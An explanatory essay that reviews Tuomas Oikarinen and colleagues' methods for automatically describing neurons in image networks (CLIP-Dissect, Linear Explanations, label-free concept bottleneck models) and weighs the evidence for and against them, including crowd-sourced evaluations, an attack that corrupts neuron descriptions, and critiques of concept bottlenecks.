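# Tuomas Oikarinen's case for scalable automated interpretability

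## The case for automating the description of neurons

Tuomas Oikarinen is a machine learning researcher who builds methods for describing, in words, what the parts of a neural network respond to. A network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set by training rather than by hand, and even the people who built it cannot tell how it reaches an answer just by reading them. Interpretability is the study of how networks reach their answers. Most of Oikarinen's work in the field concerns networks that process images, and it often uses one network to describe another.

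Oikarinen writes on his personal page that he aims to develop "scalable ways to understand deep learning" and is especially excited about using interpretability to make networks safer and more reliable. In September 2025 the page still listed him as a PhD student at UC San Diego under Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng, with an undergraduate degree from MIT. Every paper in dblp's *Tuomas P. Oikarinen*, which runs to May 2025, has co-authors, most often Weng, so the argument below is theirs as well as his.

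Oikarinen and Weng (2022) make this case most fully in *CLIP-Dissect*. They presented the method as an oral at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which marked it as a top 25% paper. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues also had a poster there, *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, on classifiers that first score named concepts and then predict from those scores. Oikarinen's publication list includes a video presentation for each. The two conference abstracts make the same case as the papers. In the poster's abstract, "scalable" means working on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and "automated" means that a new dataset takes minimal human effort.

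### Neurons, probing images and CLIP

An image network passes a picture through a series of layers. Each layer contains many neurons, and every neuron outputs a number for the picture, called its activation. In convolutional networks, a long-standing design for images, the papers count each channel as one neuron. A channel outputs a grid of numbers, one for each region of the picture, and Oikarinen and Weng average the grid to get a single activation. ResNet-50, the image classifier they study most, has 2,048 neurons in its second-to-last layer alone.

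To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers run a large set of probing images through the network and record the neuron's activation on each one. If the highest activations all come from photographs of snow, "snow" is a candidate description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) sets the stricter goal that a description should approximate the whole function from input to activation. It has to be right about which images produce low activations as well as high ones.

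The correlation score measures how well a description does this. Write aᵢ for the neuron's activation on image i, and cᵢ for how far the described concept is present in that image, from 0 to 1. Over N images, the score is:

ρ = (1/N) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − mean of a)(cᵢ − mean of c) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c)

Suppose a neuron outputs 4, 3, 1 and 0 on four photographs, and only the first two show snow. On a scale where a perfect match scores 1, the description "snow" scores about 0.95. If the first and third photographs show trees, "trees" scores about 0.32.

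The activations in this formula take almost no effort to obtain because the network computes them, but the concept values take much more work because a person or a machine has to judge every image for every concept. Most of the argument for automation is about who or what should make those judgments.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can supply them. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Training on a vast number of image-text pairs pushed the two lists closer together for true pairs and further apart for mismatched ones. The trained model can score how well any phrase fits any picture, even if nobody set up that phrase as a category in advance. SigLIP is a later model of the same kind.

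### Five premises

Laid out step by step, the argument is this:

1. Knowing what single neurons do helps people understand networks and make them safer.
2. People describe neurons well by hand, but the labour grows with the number of neurons.
3. Earlier automatic methods moved that labour into annotating data, and tied the descriptions to a fixed vocabulary.
4. Models such as CLIP already link images to words, so their scores can replace the annotation.
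5. A method built this way improves whenever someone swaps in a better model.

None of these is outlandish, but they don't all have the same support.

The papers mostly assume that single neurons are worth understanding. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, call neurons the simplest unit of a network, and call understanding them a building block of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the algorithms inside networks. *CLIP-Dissect* makes the practical argument that people need to understand networks before trusting them in safety-critical tasks, and that understanding can expose biases and failure cases. These are good reasons to understand networks, but they don't show that we should do so neuron by neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* concedes that improving safety through understanding is a vague goal and hard to measure,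 so it scores descriptions on how well they match activations. This is sensible, but it doesn't test whether the descriptions improve safety.

*CLIP-Dissect* contains one small demonstration of how neuron descriptions can be useful. Oikarinen and Weng compared the descriptions of neurons in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer with the classes the neurons feed into. The stronger the connection, the more similar the two concepts tended to be, with a correlation of 0.12 over all two million connections and 0.26 over the strongest 50,000. This is a modest finding about the network, and it exposes no bias or failure.

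There is also evidence that studying single units is less promising than it seems. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports two large experiments on feature visualization, a popular aid to manual inspection in which a program generates an image that strongly activates a unit. People learned no more from these images than from simple baselines. The institute also found that single units in vision models do not become easier to interpret as data and model size grow, and may become harder. If so, a larger network has more neurons to describe, but studying each one gives no more insight.

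*CLIP-Dissect* acknowledges that manual inspection yields high-quality explanations and objects only to the effort it takes. For evaluation alone, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that having three paid raters judge every probing image for a single description would cost about $600. At that price, checking one description for each of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer would cost more than $1.2 million.

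Other results in the same paper weaken this point. The researchers cut the cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720 by showing raters only the most informative images and combining their answers more cleverly. The layer that would have cost $1.2 million would now cost around $8,000. Human labour is evidently a less fixed obstacle than the argument implies, though the saving depended on SigLIP, which helped to pick the images.

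### What earlier automation needed from people

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, was the first method to label individual neurons automatically. Bau's team assembled Broden, a dataset of images whose pixels are labeled with the concepts they show. According to *CLIP-Dissect*, Network Dissection takes a neuron's grid of activations on each image and scales it up to the resolution of the labels. It then keeps only the places where the activation is among the neuron's top 0.5% across the whole dataset. This produces a mask showing where in each image the neuron is highly active.

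Network Dissection then compares this mask with the labelled area for every concept in Broden. For each concept, it computes the intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together, with both areas summed over all images. If this ratio exceeds 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector of that concept. The threshold is low. If a neuron's mask covers 1,000 pixels and the dogs in the dataset cover 1,500, an overlap of 100 pixels gives 100/2,400, or about 0.042, which is enough for the neuron to count as a dog detector.

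Network Dissection can only name concepts that are labelled in Broden, and adding a concept means labelling more pixels. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the output neurons of a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, where the correct description of each neuron is the name of its class. Broden overlaps heavily with this set of places but contained only 267 of the 365 names, so Network Dissection could not give the exact answer for the other 98. Later variants relaxed this limit but did not remove it. Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas combined Broden's concepts into formulas such as "cat OR dog", while Bau's team replaced the human labels with the output of a segmentation model, which needs densely labelled images to train.

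MILAN, introduced by Evan Hernandez and colleagues in 2022, instead uses a captioning model to describe neurons. People looked at the images that activated a neuron most and described in writing what they saw. Hernandez's team then trained the model to predict these descriptions from the images. For a new neuron, MILAN generates a free-text caption from the 15 images that activate it most.

The complaint about a fixed vocabulary applies to Network Dissection but not really to MILAN, which can produce any phrase. Both methods, however, depend on annotation. Oikarinen and Weng tried a version of MILAN trained only on neurons from place-recognition networks, and it struggled with concepts like spiders in a network for general photographs. Other captions were true but too broad, such as "vehicles" for a neuron that responds to buses.

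MILAN's reliance on 15 images is also a problem. For *Linear Explanations*, Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the network's predictions changed on 50,000 images. The 15 images with the highest activations accounted for only about 0.26% of a neuron's total effect on average. Their own *CLIP-Dissect* relies on the top 100 images, which still account for only about 1.5%.

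### Putting a model in the annotator's place

*CLIP-Dissect* removes the need for annotated images. CLIP scores every probing image against every entry in a concept set, and the neuron gets the concept whose scores best match its activations. The images can therefore come from anywhere, and the concept set can be a list of 20,000 common English words. Describing five layers of ResNet-50 takes about four minutes. The method still depends on people's work, but it is cheap because they have already written the texts CLIP learned from and someone has already paid for the training.

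But CLIP is itself a neural network that nobody fully understands. If it confuses two concepts, the confusion passes into the neuron descriptions, and a reader can't easily tell whether a strange description reflects the network under study or CLIP. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that the method works well only on concepts and images that CLIP handles well and may fail on others, such as astronomical images.

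They extended this worry to the automatic grading of descriptions. In their test, a second model, the simulator, predicts the neuron's activations from the description. In *Linear Explanations* they argue that the simulator should not be the model that wrote the description. Otherwise a misunderstood concept, or even an unreadable code, could earn a high score because the describer and simulator share it. They used two different SigLIP models, which only partly solves the problem, since models from one family may well share blind spots. They also repeated the comparison with a simulator from another family, and SigLIP's descriptions still did better.

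Human annotation is also noisy. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation*, Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% among paid raters. If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark nearly 1,300 others. For rare concepts, replacing people with a model therefore exchanges one noisy source for another. The model's errors, however, are systematic. Adding more raters averages out their independent errors, but asking CLIP the same question again gives the same answer.

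The claim that these methods improve with each better model has some support. Oikarinen and Weng contrast *CLIP-Dissect* with Network Dissection and MILAN, which they say can't really improve without a new dataset. Two years later, they replaced CLIP with SigLIP. When CLIP is used as a classifier, it divides a fixed total probability among the candidate concepts, so a higher probability for a dog leaves less for a ball in the same photograph. SigLIP scores each concept separately. The swap took a little extra work, because the researchers also fitted two extra parameters on human-labelled ImageNet images to bring SigLIP's scores into line with human judgement.

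Average correlation scores for ResNet-50 then rose from 0.19 with *CLIP-Dissect* to 0.38 with the new method. But that method also describes each neuron with a weighted list of concepts instead of a single one, and it still reached 0.29 with ImageNet's labels in place of SigLIP. A good part of the gain probably came from the richer descriptions.

A more capable model doesn't guarantee a better description either. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2025) use language models to write descriptions in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, which Oikarinen co-wrote. They report that people picked these descriptions as best more than twice as often as those from the strongest rival method. But when Oikarinen and colleagues had raters judge descriptions against all of a neuron's activations, not just the highest ones, the linear explanations scored higher than those from the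 language-model methods.

### Cheap descriptions and false ones

The argument's weakest point is that the expense of manual work gives a reason to want cheaper descriptions but no reason to believe them. Oikarinen and Weng checked 500 randomly chosen neurons and judged *CLIP-Dissect*'s description a good match for 65.5%. If that rate held across a layer of 2,048 neurons, about 700 would have a poor description, and readers couldn't tell which ones from the text of the descriptions alone.

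Other researchers have since reported better results. In the abstract of a December 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt reports a pipeline that produces neuron descriptions at or slightly above human quality. This largely answers the objection that automated descriptions must be worse than human ones. The descriptions may still be wrong, because people also struggle with neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

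Oikarinen and his co-authors acknowledge the danger in their papers' impact statements. They expect their work to do mostly good by making it less likely that someone deploys an unsafe or unreliable model where it matters. But *Linear Explanations* warns that explanations can give "the illusion of understanding" without being faithful to the model, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* warns against relying on "interpretability illusions". A confident but false description may be worse for safety than none, because an engineer who has read it may be less careful with the neuron than one who knows they don't understand it.

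Their remedy is to test descriptions more rigorously, as much of Oikarinen's later work does. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the framework for comparing these tests a good starting point, but finds that the field still lacks a rigorous theory of when to trust a neuron description.

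## Naming neurons with an image-and-text model

CLIP-Dissect was the first method Oikarinen and Weng built on this argument. It works in three steps.

First, CLIP scores every probing image against every word in the concept set, producing a table, or matrix, with a row for each image and a column for each word. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 20,000 English words, the table holds a billion scores. But CLIP only has to process 70,000 items to fill it, and the same table can be reused for every neuron in every network.

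Next, the method runs the images through the network under study and records each neuron's average activation on each image. This gives each neuron a column of numbers, one per image.

Finally, the method compares the neuron's column with each word's column and picks the word that matches best. This is the hardest step, because there are several ways to measure a match. The simplest is cosine similarity, which checks whether two columns point in the same direction. When Oikarinen and Weng tested it on ResNet-50's output neurons, it found the right class name for only 15.9% of them, while their best measure found it for 95%. They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron.

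### Choosing the best word

The better measures come from weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI), which looks only at the images that activate the neuron most. Call this set of images B. The score of a word t is:

WPMI(t) = log p(t|B) − λ · log p(t)

Here p(t|B) is the probability that the word t describes every image in B. The method computes it by multiplying the probabilities CLIP gives t on each image. The second term corrects for words that fit almost anything. Oikarinen and Weng estimate p(t) by averaging p(t|B) over all the neurons in the layer, and λ sets the weight of the correction.

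Suppose B contains two images and λ is 0.6. CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 0.4 on each image, and its prior p(t) is 0.01. "Animal" gets 0.5 on each, with a prior of 0.16. Using natural logarithms:

- dog: 2 · log 0.4 − 0.6 · log 0.01 ≈ −1.83 + 2.76 = 0.93
- animal: 2 · log 0.5 − 0.6 · log 0.16 ≈ −1.39 + 1.10 = −0.29

"Dog" is the chosen name even though "animal" fits both images better, because "animal" would also fit the top images of many other neurons. Real probabilities are far smaller, since the probabilities of 20,000 words must add up to 1, but the arithmetic is the same.

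A large λ can favor a rare word that fits the images poorly. For example, "whippet" has a prior of 0.0001, and CLIP gives it a probability of only 0.1 on each of the two images. At λ = 0.6 it scores 0.92, just behind "dog", but at λ = 1 it beats "dog" by 4.61 to 2.77.

WPMI also needs a fixed size for B, which Oikarinen and Weng set at 28 images. But some neurons have many images that show their concept and others have few. SoftWPMI, the version they prefer, relaxes this by giving each image x a probability m(x) of belonging to B. The first term becomes:

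Σ log(1 + m(x) · (p(t|x) − 1))

An image counts exactly as before if m(x) is 1, and adds log 1, which is 0, if m(x) is 0. In practice, m(x) falls steadily from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all the others.

The change limits how much one odd image can lower a word's total. Suppose CLIP gives "dog" a probability of only 0.001 on the hundredth image. WPMI would multiply the word's total by 0.001 if that image were in B, while SoftWPMI multiplies it by about 0.031. WPMI found the right class for 87% of the output neurons, and SoftWPMI found it for 95%.

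### The 2023 results

CLIP-Dissect's clearest advantage at the time was speed. It described five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes 50 seconds, while MILAN took 55 minutes 30 seconds and Network Dissection took more than four hours for the same layers.

The 95% figure comes from a test in which the concept set was the list of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, so the right answer was always available. The probing images also came from ImageNet. With images from CIFAR-100 instead, accuracy fell to 46.2%.

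Even the lower figure is surprising, because CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably the neurons' activations and CLIP's scores for "heron" both rise a little on the same vaguely heron-like shapes.

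Success on output neurons may not carry over to hidden neurons, which are the ones people want explained. Training teaches each output neuron to respond to one class with a known English name, but it doesn't do this for hidden neurons. A hidden neuron may respond to a texture or to several unrelated things, and then no entry in the concept set is right. Oikarinen and Weng also chose WPMI's settings based on results for output neurons, so those settings may work less well for hidden ones.

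For hidden neurons, much of the evidence is human judgement. The 65.5% rate of good matches that Oikarinen and Weng reported came from two evaluators, who judged neurons from ResNet-50 and from a smaller network for recognising places. They looked at the ten images that activated each neuron most and answered yes, maybe or no to whether the description matched. The rate is an average that counts each "maybe" as half a match. It ranged from 41% to 81.5% across layers and was generally lowest in the middle layers.

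In a later study, paid raters gave CLIP-Dissect's descriptions an average of 3.57 out of 5. Randomly chosen words averaged 2.61, only 0.96 points lower.

Oikarinen and Weng also ran a test that doesn't rely on opinion. For each image, they found the hidden neuron that contributed most to ResNet-50's answer, then guessed the image's class from that neuron's description alone. CLIP-Dissect's descriptions gave the right class for 10.3% of images, compared with 3.4% for Network Dissection's and 2.3% for MILAN's. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right about 0.1% of the time, so the descriptions of hidden neurons carry information.

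The matching score can also help readers spot bad descriptions. Neurons whose best word scored above 0.16 had an average rating of 75%, compared with 53% for the rest. But the researchers chose that cutoff using the same ratings, so it may work less well on new neurons.

### Blind spots, lost positions and altered images

CLIP's mistakes are easiest to see in early layers, where neurons tend to detect colours and simple patterns. CLIP-Dissect labelled one such neuron "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes, and another "underwater" when it was probably detecting blue. It completely missed a neuron that responds to white backgrounds. CLIP learned from captions, and captions for photographs of zebras rarely mention the stripes.

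Oikarinen and Weng's answer to such mistakes is to use a better model, but this helps less than one might expect. When they ran their later method, Linear Explanations, with CLIP instead of SigLIP, its average correlation score for ResNet-50's second-to-last layer fell only from 0.38 to 0.32. Most of the gain over CLIP-Dissect's 0.19 therefore came from the new method rather than the new model.

Averaging a neuron's grid of activations is also a problem because it discards where in the picture the neuron responded. A neuron that responds strongly to one corner can have the same average as one that responds weakly everywhere. This does no harm in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, since the network itself averages the grid in its next step. In the three earlier layers that Oikarinen and Weng scored, CLIP-Dissect's correlation drops to between 0.05 and 0.10. They attribute this partly to the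 lost positions and partly to neurons that are harder to describe. They say their later method could use labels for individual pixels instead, but this would take more computation.

Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), from the same group, raised a more worrying objection in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*. They asked whether someone could change a neuron's description without altering the network. They imagined an auditor checking a model for bias with images supplied by its developer, who has a reason to cheat.

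Their attack slightly alters the pixels of some probing images to lower a neuron's activation where the original concept appears and raise it where a chosen false concept appears. They changed Network Dissection's description of one neuron from "bus" to "bed" by altering fewer than 5% of the images. Altering fewer than 10% of the images, by at most 4 of the 255 brightness levels, changed more than 80% of Network Dissection's descriptions of neurons in the higher layers.

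Random noise with a standard deviation of 2% of the brightness range also changed about 28% of MILAN's descriptions in a deep layer, but only 6% of Network Dissection's. The 28% probably includes some harmless rewording. Srivastava and colleagues counted a MILAN description as changed when its similarity to the original fell below a cutoff, and by that measure "blue areas in pictures" and "blue skies" count as different descriptions.

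They did not test CLIP-Dissect, but it also relies on the images with the highest activations, so I see no good reason to expect it to be immune. *Linear Explanations* expresses the hope that describing a neuron's whole range of activations will make such attacks harder, but does not test this.

### Beyond single words

Some neurons respond to something that no single word captures. CLIP-Dissect can accept phrases, but someone has to put them in the concept set first. Describe-and-Dissect, the language-model method of Bai and colleagues, generates its own descriptions. A captioning model describes the images that activate the neuron most, and a language model condenses the captions into a few candidate descriptions. An image generator then creates pictures of each candidate, and the method selects one candidate based on how the neuron responds to those pictures.

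This approach frees the descriptions from a fixed list, but it still starts from the highest activations. A neuron with one role at high activations and another at lower ones will get a fluent description of only the first role. For example, Oikarinen and Weng found that neuron 136 in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer activates most strongly for snow and skiing, and more weakly for dog-like animals. The earlier methods they compared did not identify the neuron's response to these animals.

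Linear Explanations describes each of these polysemantic neurons as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which can be used to predict the neuron's activation. If SigLIP gives a picture a 0.9 probability of showing a dog and 0.1 of showing a cat, the predicted activation is 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.9. For a second picture with the probabilities reversed, it is 2.1, whereas the description "dog" alone would predict very little activation.

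To find the weights, the method fits the neuron's activations on 70% of the probing images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a short list from the concepts with the largest weights, each time adding the one that improves the prediction most. It stops at ten concepts or when the correlation on held-out images rises by less than 0.02. The lists for ResNet-50's second-to-last layer average 4.7 concepts. SigLIP runs over the images once, which takes half an hour, and each neuron then takes about four seconds.

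The lists are better than single words but still poor substitutes for the neurons. Oikarinen and Weng replaced each neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's performance changed. On their scale, 1 means a perfect replacement, and 0 means no better than always using the neuron's average activation. Linear Explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng think much of the difficulty is that many neurons have no simple explanation.

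### The 2026 comparison with paid raters

A program graded most of these results, so a comparison based on human judgement matters. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) published one in *Beyond Top Activations*, the final version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation*. It uses more raters and images than the 2025 draft and reports a rater error rate of about 23%, up from 13%.

The researchers took 100 neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Five methods each gave every neuron one description, producing 1,000 neuron-description pairs. For each pair, three raters looked at 180 images and marked those that showed the described concept. The study cost $2,160, compared with about $90,000 using older techniques.

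Besides CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, the field included INVERT, which builds descriptions from a dataset's existing labels, and MAIA, a language-model agent that writes and runs code to test its guesses about a neuron. Like the others, Linear Explanations had to use a single concept per neuron.

Much of the saving comes from choosing the images well. A random sample of 180 images may not include a single example of a rare concept. The researchers therefore favoured images where both the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate of the concept were far from average. To correct for this, they gave over-sampled images less weight, so an image ten times as likely to appear as under random sampling counts a tenth as much. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that this method cuts the number of images needed about 13-fold.

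The other saving comes from how they combine the ratings. They start with a prior probability that the concept is present and update it with each rater's answer, allowing for the 23% error rate. The prior can be the same for every image, or it can come from SigLIP. Suppose two of three raters say that an image shows a dog. A uniform prior of 5% leads to a final probability of about 15%, while a SigLIP prior of 90% leads to about 97%.

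The table gives the average correlation scores over both networks under each prior:

| Method | Ratings with SigLIP prior | Ratings with uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (one concept) | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear Explanations comes first and CLIP-Dissect second in both columns, as they did in the draft. MAIA did worse than CLIP-Dissect and cost far more, at about $180 in language-model fees to describe the 200 neurons. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes the weaker results of the language-model methods to their focus on high activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and to the uneven quality of what they write. But MAIA ran on GPT-4o and Describe-and-Dissect on a small Llama model, both well behind current models, so the ranking is weak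 evidence of how an agent built on a current model would do.

All this use of SigLIP might favour Linear Explanations, which itself relies on SigLIP. The choice of images probably doesn't give it an advantage, because the weighting corrects for that choice on average. The SigLIP prior is more likely to, because if SigLIP wrongly detects a concept in certain images, Linear Explanations may assign that concept to the neuron, and the prior will then help to confirm it.

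The uniform prior removes this second influence, so it gives the result closest to one based on human ratings alone, although SigLIP still chose the images. With this prior, Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks from 0.067 to 0.016 and is not statistically significant for either network. Its lead over the other three methods remains significant. The smaller lead doesn't prove that SigLIP biased the comparison, because ratings without its help are also noisier and could hide a real difference.

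An earlier check suggests some bias towards the SigLIP version of Linear Explanations. Its lead over the version built on human labels halved, from 0.085 to 0.042, when Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP to grade both. The study with paid raters left out the label version, which would have been a useful control.

The scores are low in every column. A correlation of 0.2 means the description accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Descriptions of some neurons score much higher. One neuron in the vision transformer seems to respond only to mountain goats and ibex, and its description scores above 0.5. The researchers found no neuron like that in ResNet-50, where one neuron they examined responds to both trains and invertebrates.

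## Building interpretable classifiers without concept labels

CLIP-Dissect names the neurons of a trained network, where what each neuron responds to is already fixed, and some of them have no good name. The alternative is for people to choose the concepts first and train neurons to fit them, as Pang Wei Koh and colleagues did in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A concept bottleneck model is a classifier with a layer in which each neuron stands for one chosen concept, such as "a red head". The class prediction depends only on this layer's outputs, so a reader can see which concepts led to it.

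A user can also correct such a model. If the "red head" neuron activates on a bird with a brown head, the user can set it to zero and see whether the prediction changes. This is hard in an ordinary network because even if researchers find a combination of neurons that tracks a concept, they don't know how to alter the activations so that only that concept changes.

Oikarinen and colleagues saw two problems with the original design. Someone has to label the training images for every concept, and the finished model is often much less accurate than a standard network. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou had already identified both in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), where they proposed taking concepts from other labelled datasets or deriving them from text with a model like CLIP. Oikarinen and colleagues objected that using other datasets still requires labels, and that deriving concepts from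 text works only for classifiers built on CLIP's own image network.

### Four steps

The label-free method converts an existing network into a concept bottleneck model. It leaves most of the network, known as the backbone, unchanged and replaces the last layer with two new ones.

The method begins by asking GPT-3 to list each class's most important features, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters then delete concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or to another concept, or apparently absent from the training images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, GPT-3 proposed 177 concepts, and the filters reduced these to 147. They removed "a cat", which would explain nothing about the class "cat", and "4 wheels", which duplicated "four wheels".

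Next, the method runs every training image through the backbone, saves the resulting features, and uses CLIP to score every image against every concept. This is the slowest step, but any later model on the same data can reuse the results.

The third step trains the concept layer. This layer multiplies the backbone's features, f(x), by a matrix W_c to produce one number per concept. Training adjusts W_c until each neuron's activations resemble CLIP's scores for its concept. SoftWPMI, the best matching measure in CLIP-Dissect, can't guide this training because it isn't differentiable, so the researchers designed a replacement called cos cubed:

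sim(q, p) = Σᵢ qᵢ³pᵢ³ / (√Σᵢ qᵢ⁶ · √Σᵢ pᵢ⁶)

Here qᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i and pᵢ is CLIP's score for the concept, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect match scores 1. Cubing gives most of the influence to the images with extreme values. An image with both values at 3 adds 729 to the sum in the numerator, while one with both at 1 adds only 1. Without cubing, they would add 9 and 1. When the researchers used cos cubed to name ResNet-50's output neurons, they got the right class for 87.4% of them, compared with 95% using SoftWPMI.

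The method then drops every concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45, a cut-off the researchers chose by hand. For CIFAR-10, this step removed five more concepts, including "a coffee mug" and "a bed", and left 142.

Finally, the method fits a layer of weights, W_F, that predicts the class from the concept activations. A penalty pushes most weights to zero, and the researchers set its strength so that each class keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights. A concept's contribution to a class is its weight times its activation, and the class's score is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. For one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, the largest contribution came from "a red head", and the absence of "a rosy breast" also raised the class's score.

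### The 2023 results

This was the first concept bottleneck model to work on ImageNet, where it used about 4,500 concepts. The table compares its accuracy with that of the standard network and a sparse version, which has a similarly small number of weights per class but no named concepts. CUB is a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and Places365 covers 365 kinds of place.

| Dataset | Standard | Standard, sparse | Label-free |
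|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% |
| CUB | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| Places365 | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |

The label-free model loses about four points of accuracy on ImageNet, and part of that loss comes from sparsity rather than from the concepts. Without the sparsity limit on its weights, the model reached 74.09%, but its ten largest contributions then explained almost none of a decision.

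In a later user study by Oikarinen and colleagues, paid raters looked at the ten images that most activated each concept neuron and scored how well the neuron's name fitted them. The average was 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for ordinary ResNet-50 neurons with names from CLIP-Dissect. The improvement is small and was measured only on each neuron's top activations.

Other raters compared explanations of single decisions, each a list of five concept names. About 65% preferred the label-free model's list to the standard network's. The raters could not see whether the network had relied on those concepts, so the result shows only that the explanations are plausible.

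In the most interesting demonstration, the researchers manually repaired the ImageNet model, which had mistaken a hamper for a shopping basket. They noticed that hampers are more often woven, so they raised the weight from "made of rope or string" to "hamper" and lowered the weight to "shopping basket" by the same amount. For example, if "hamper" trails by 1.5 and the concept's activation is 2.5, changing each weight by 0.4 shifts the gap by 2 × 0.4 × 2.5 = 2, which puts "hamper" ahead by 0.5.

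Five such edits corrected 38 predictions and broke 17, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. Accuracy on the ten classes involved rose 4.2 points. The researchers selected edits that helped on the validation images and measured the gain on those same images, so it would probably be smaller on new ones. Still, it's hard to imagine anyone making these edits in an ordinary final layer, where the weights have no names.

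Like CLIP-Dissect, the method works best where CLIP works well. For small, specialised datasets that already have concept labels, such as medical ones, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend a method that learns from those labels. They also suggest that a human expert help choose the concepts, because GPT-3 may miss important ones.

### Nonsense concepts

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that this design lets the classifier bypass its concepts. The two new layers are both plain matrix multiplications, and two of these in a row amount to one:

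W_F (W_c f(x)) = (W_F W_c) f(x) = W f(x)

The whole model therefore computes something that a single ordinary layer could compute from the backbone's features. The concepts could still matter if W_c restricts which W the model can reach. But when there are at least as many concepts as features, W_c usually doesn't restrict W, because some choice of W_F will produce any given W. The ImageNet model meets this condition, with about 4,500 concepts and 2,048 features. The CUB model has only 211 concepts for 512 features, so its concept layer does constrain the classifier.

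Tapli and colleagues tested a linear model of this kind on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It scored about 88% with sensible concepts, and still scored over 85% when the concepts were random strings such as "yeoxs" or words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law.

Accuracy therefore can't show that a model's concepts matter. A 2023 test by Oikarinen and colleagues hinted at this. Their model's CIFAR-10 accuracy was 86.26% with all the concept filters and 86.56% with none, although the unfiltered model explained "automobile" mainly by "cars", "car" and "a car". This didn't trouble the researchers, who had designed the filters to make explanations clearer, not to raise accuracy, but it meant that the accuracy table was no evidence for the explanations.

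It's less clear that the 85% applies to the label-free method itself, which has two safeguards that the algebra leaves out. Undoing the concept layer generally takes weights on a large share of the concepts, while the method allows about 30 per class. The method also discards concepts that fall below the 0.45 similarity cut-off. Tapli and colleagues trained their own linear model to match scores from SAIL, another image-and-text model. They penalised large weights in the final layer but don't report the number of weights per class or a similarity cut-off.

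The cut-off probably wouldn't have removed much of the nonsense. It only checks whether a neuron reproduces CLIP's scores, and CLIP will score even "yeoxs" against any picture. If those scores vary in a regular way with the image's content, a neuron can learn them even if they are meaningless. The earlier filter, which drops concepts that never get a high CLIP score, might catch more of the nonsense.

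The sparsity limit has had a more direct test. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, examined a concept layer filled with random numbers and never trained. They proved that a linear classifier on top of k such concepts can imitate any linear classifier on d features with an expected squared error of at most

λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖²

when k is below d, and of zero once k reaches d. Here w holds the weights of the classifier to imitate, and λ_max measures how widely the features vary. With 2,048 features, 512 random concepts bring the bound down by a quarter, and 2,048 bring it to zero.

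The theorem puts no limit on the number of weights, so Srivastava and colleagues added one. They define the number of effective concepts as the average number of nonzero weights per class and compare models at the same value. These are the accuracies with five per class:

| Dataset and backbone | Random layer | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
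| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

On three of the four datasets, the label-free model clearly beats random numbers, so a strict limit does make its concepts matter. On CUB it loses to them by 15 points. This backbone had probably already learned to tell the 200 species apart, so almost any mixture of its features helps to identify a bird.

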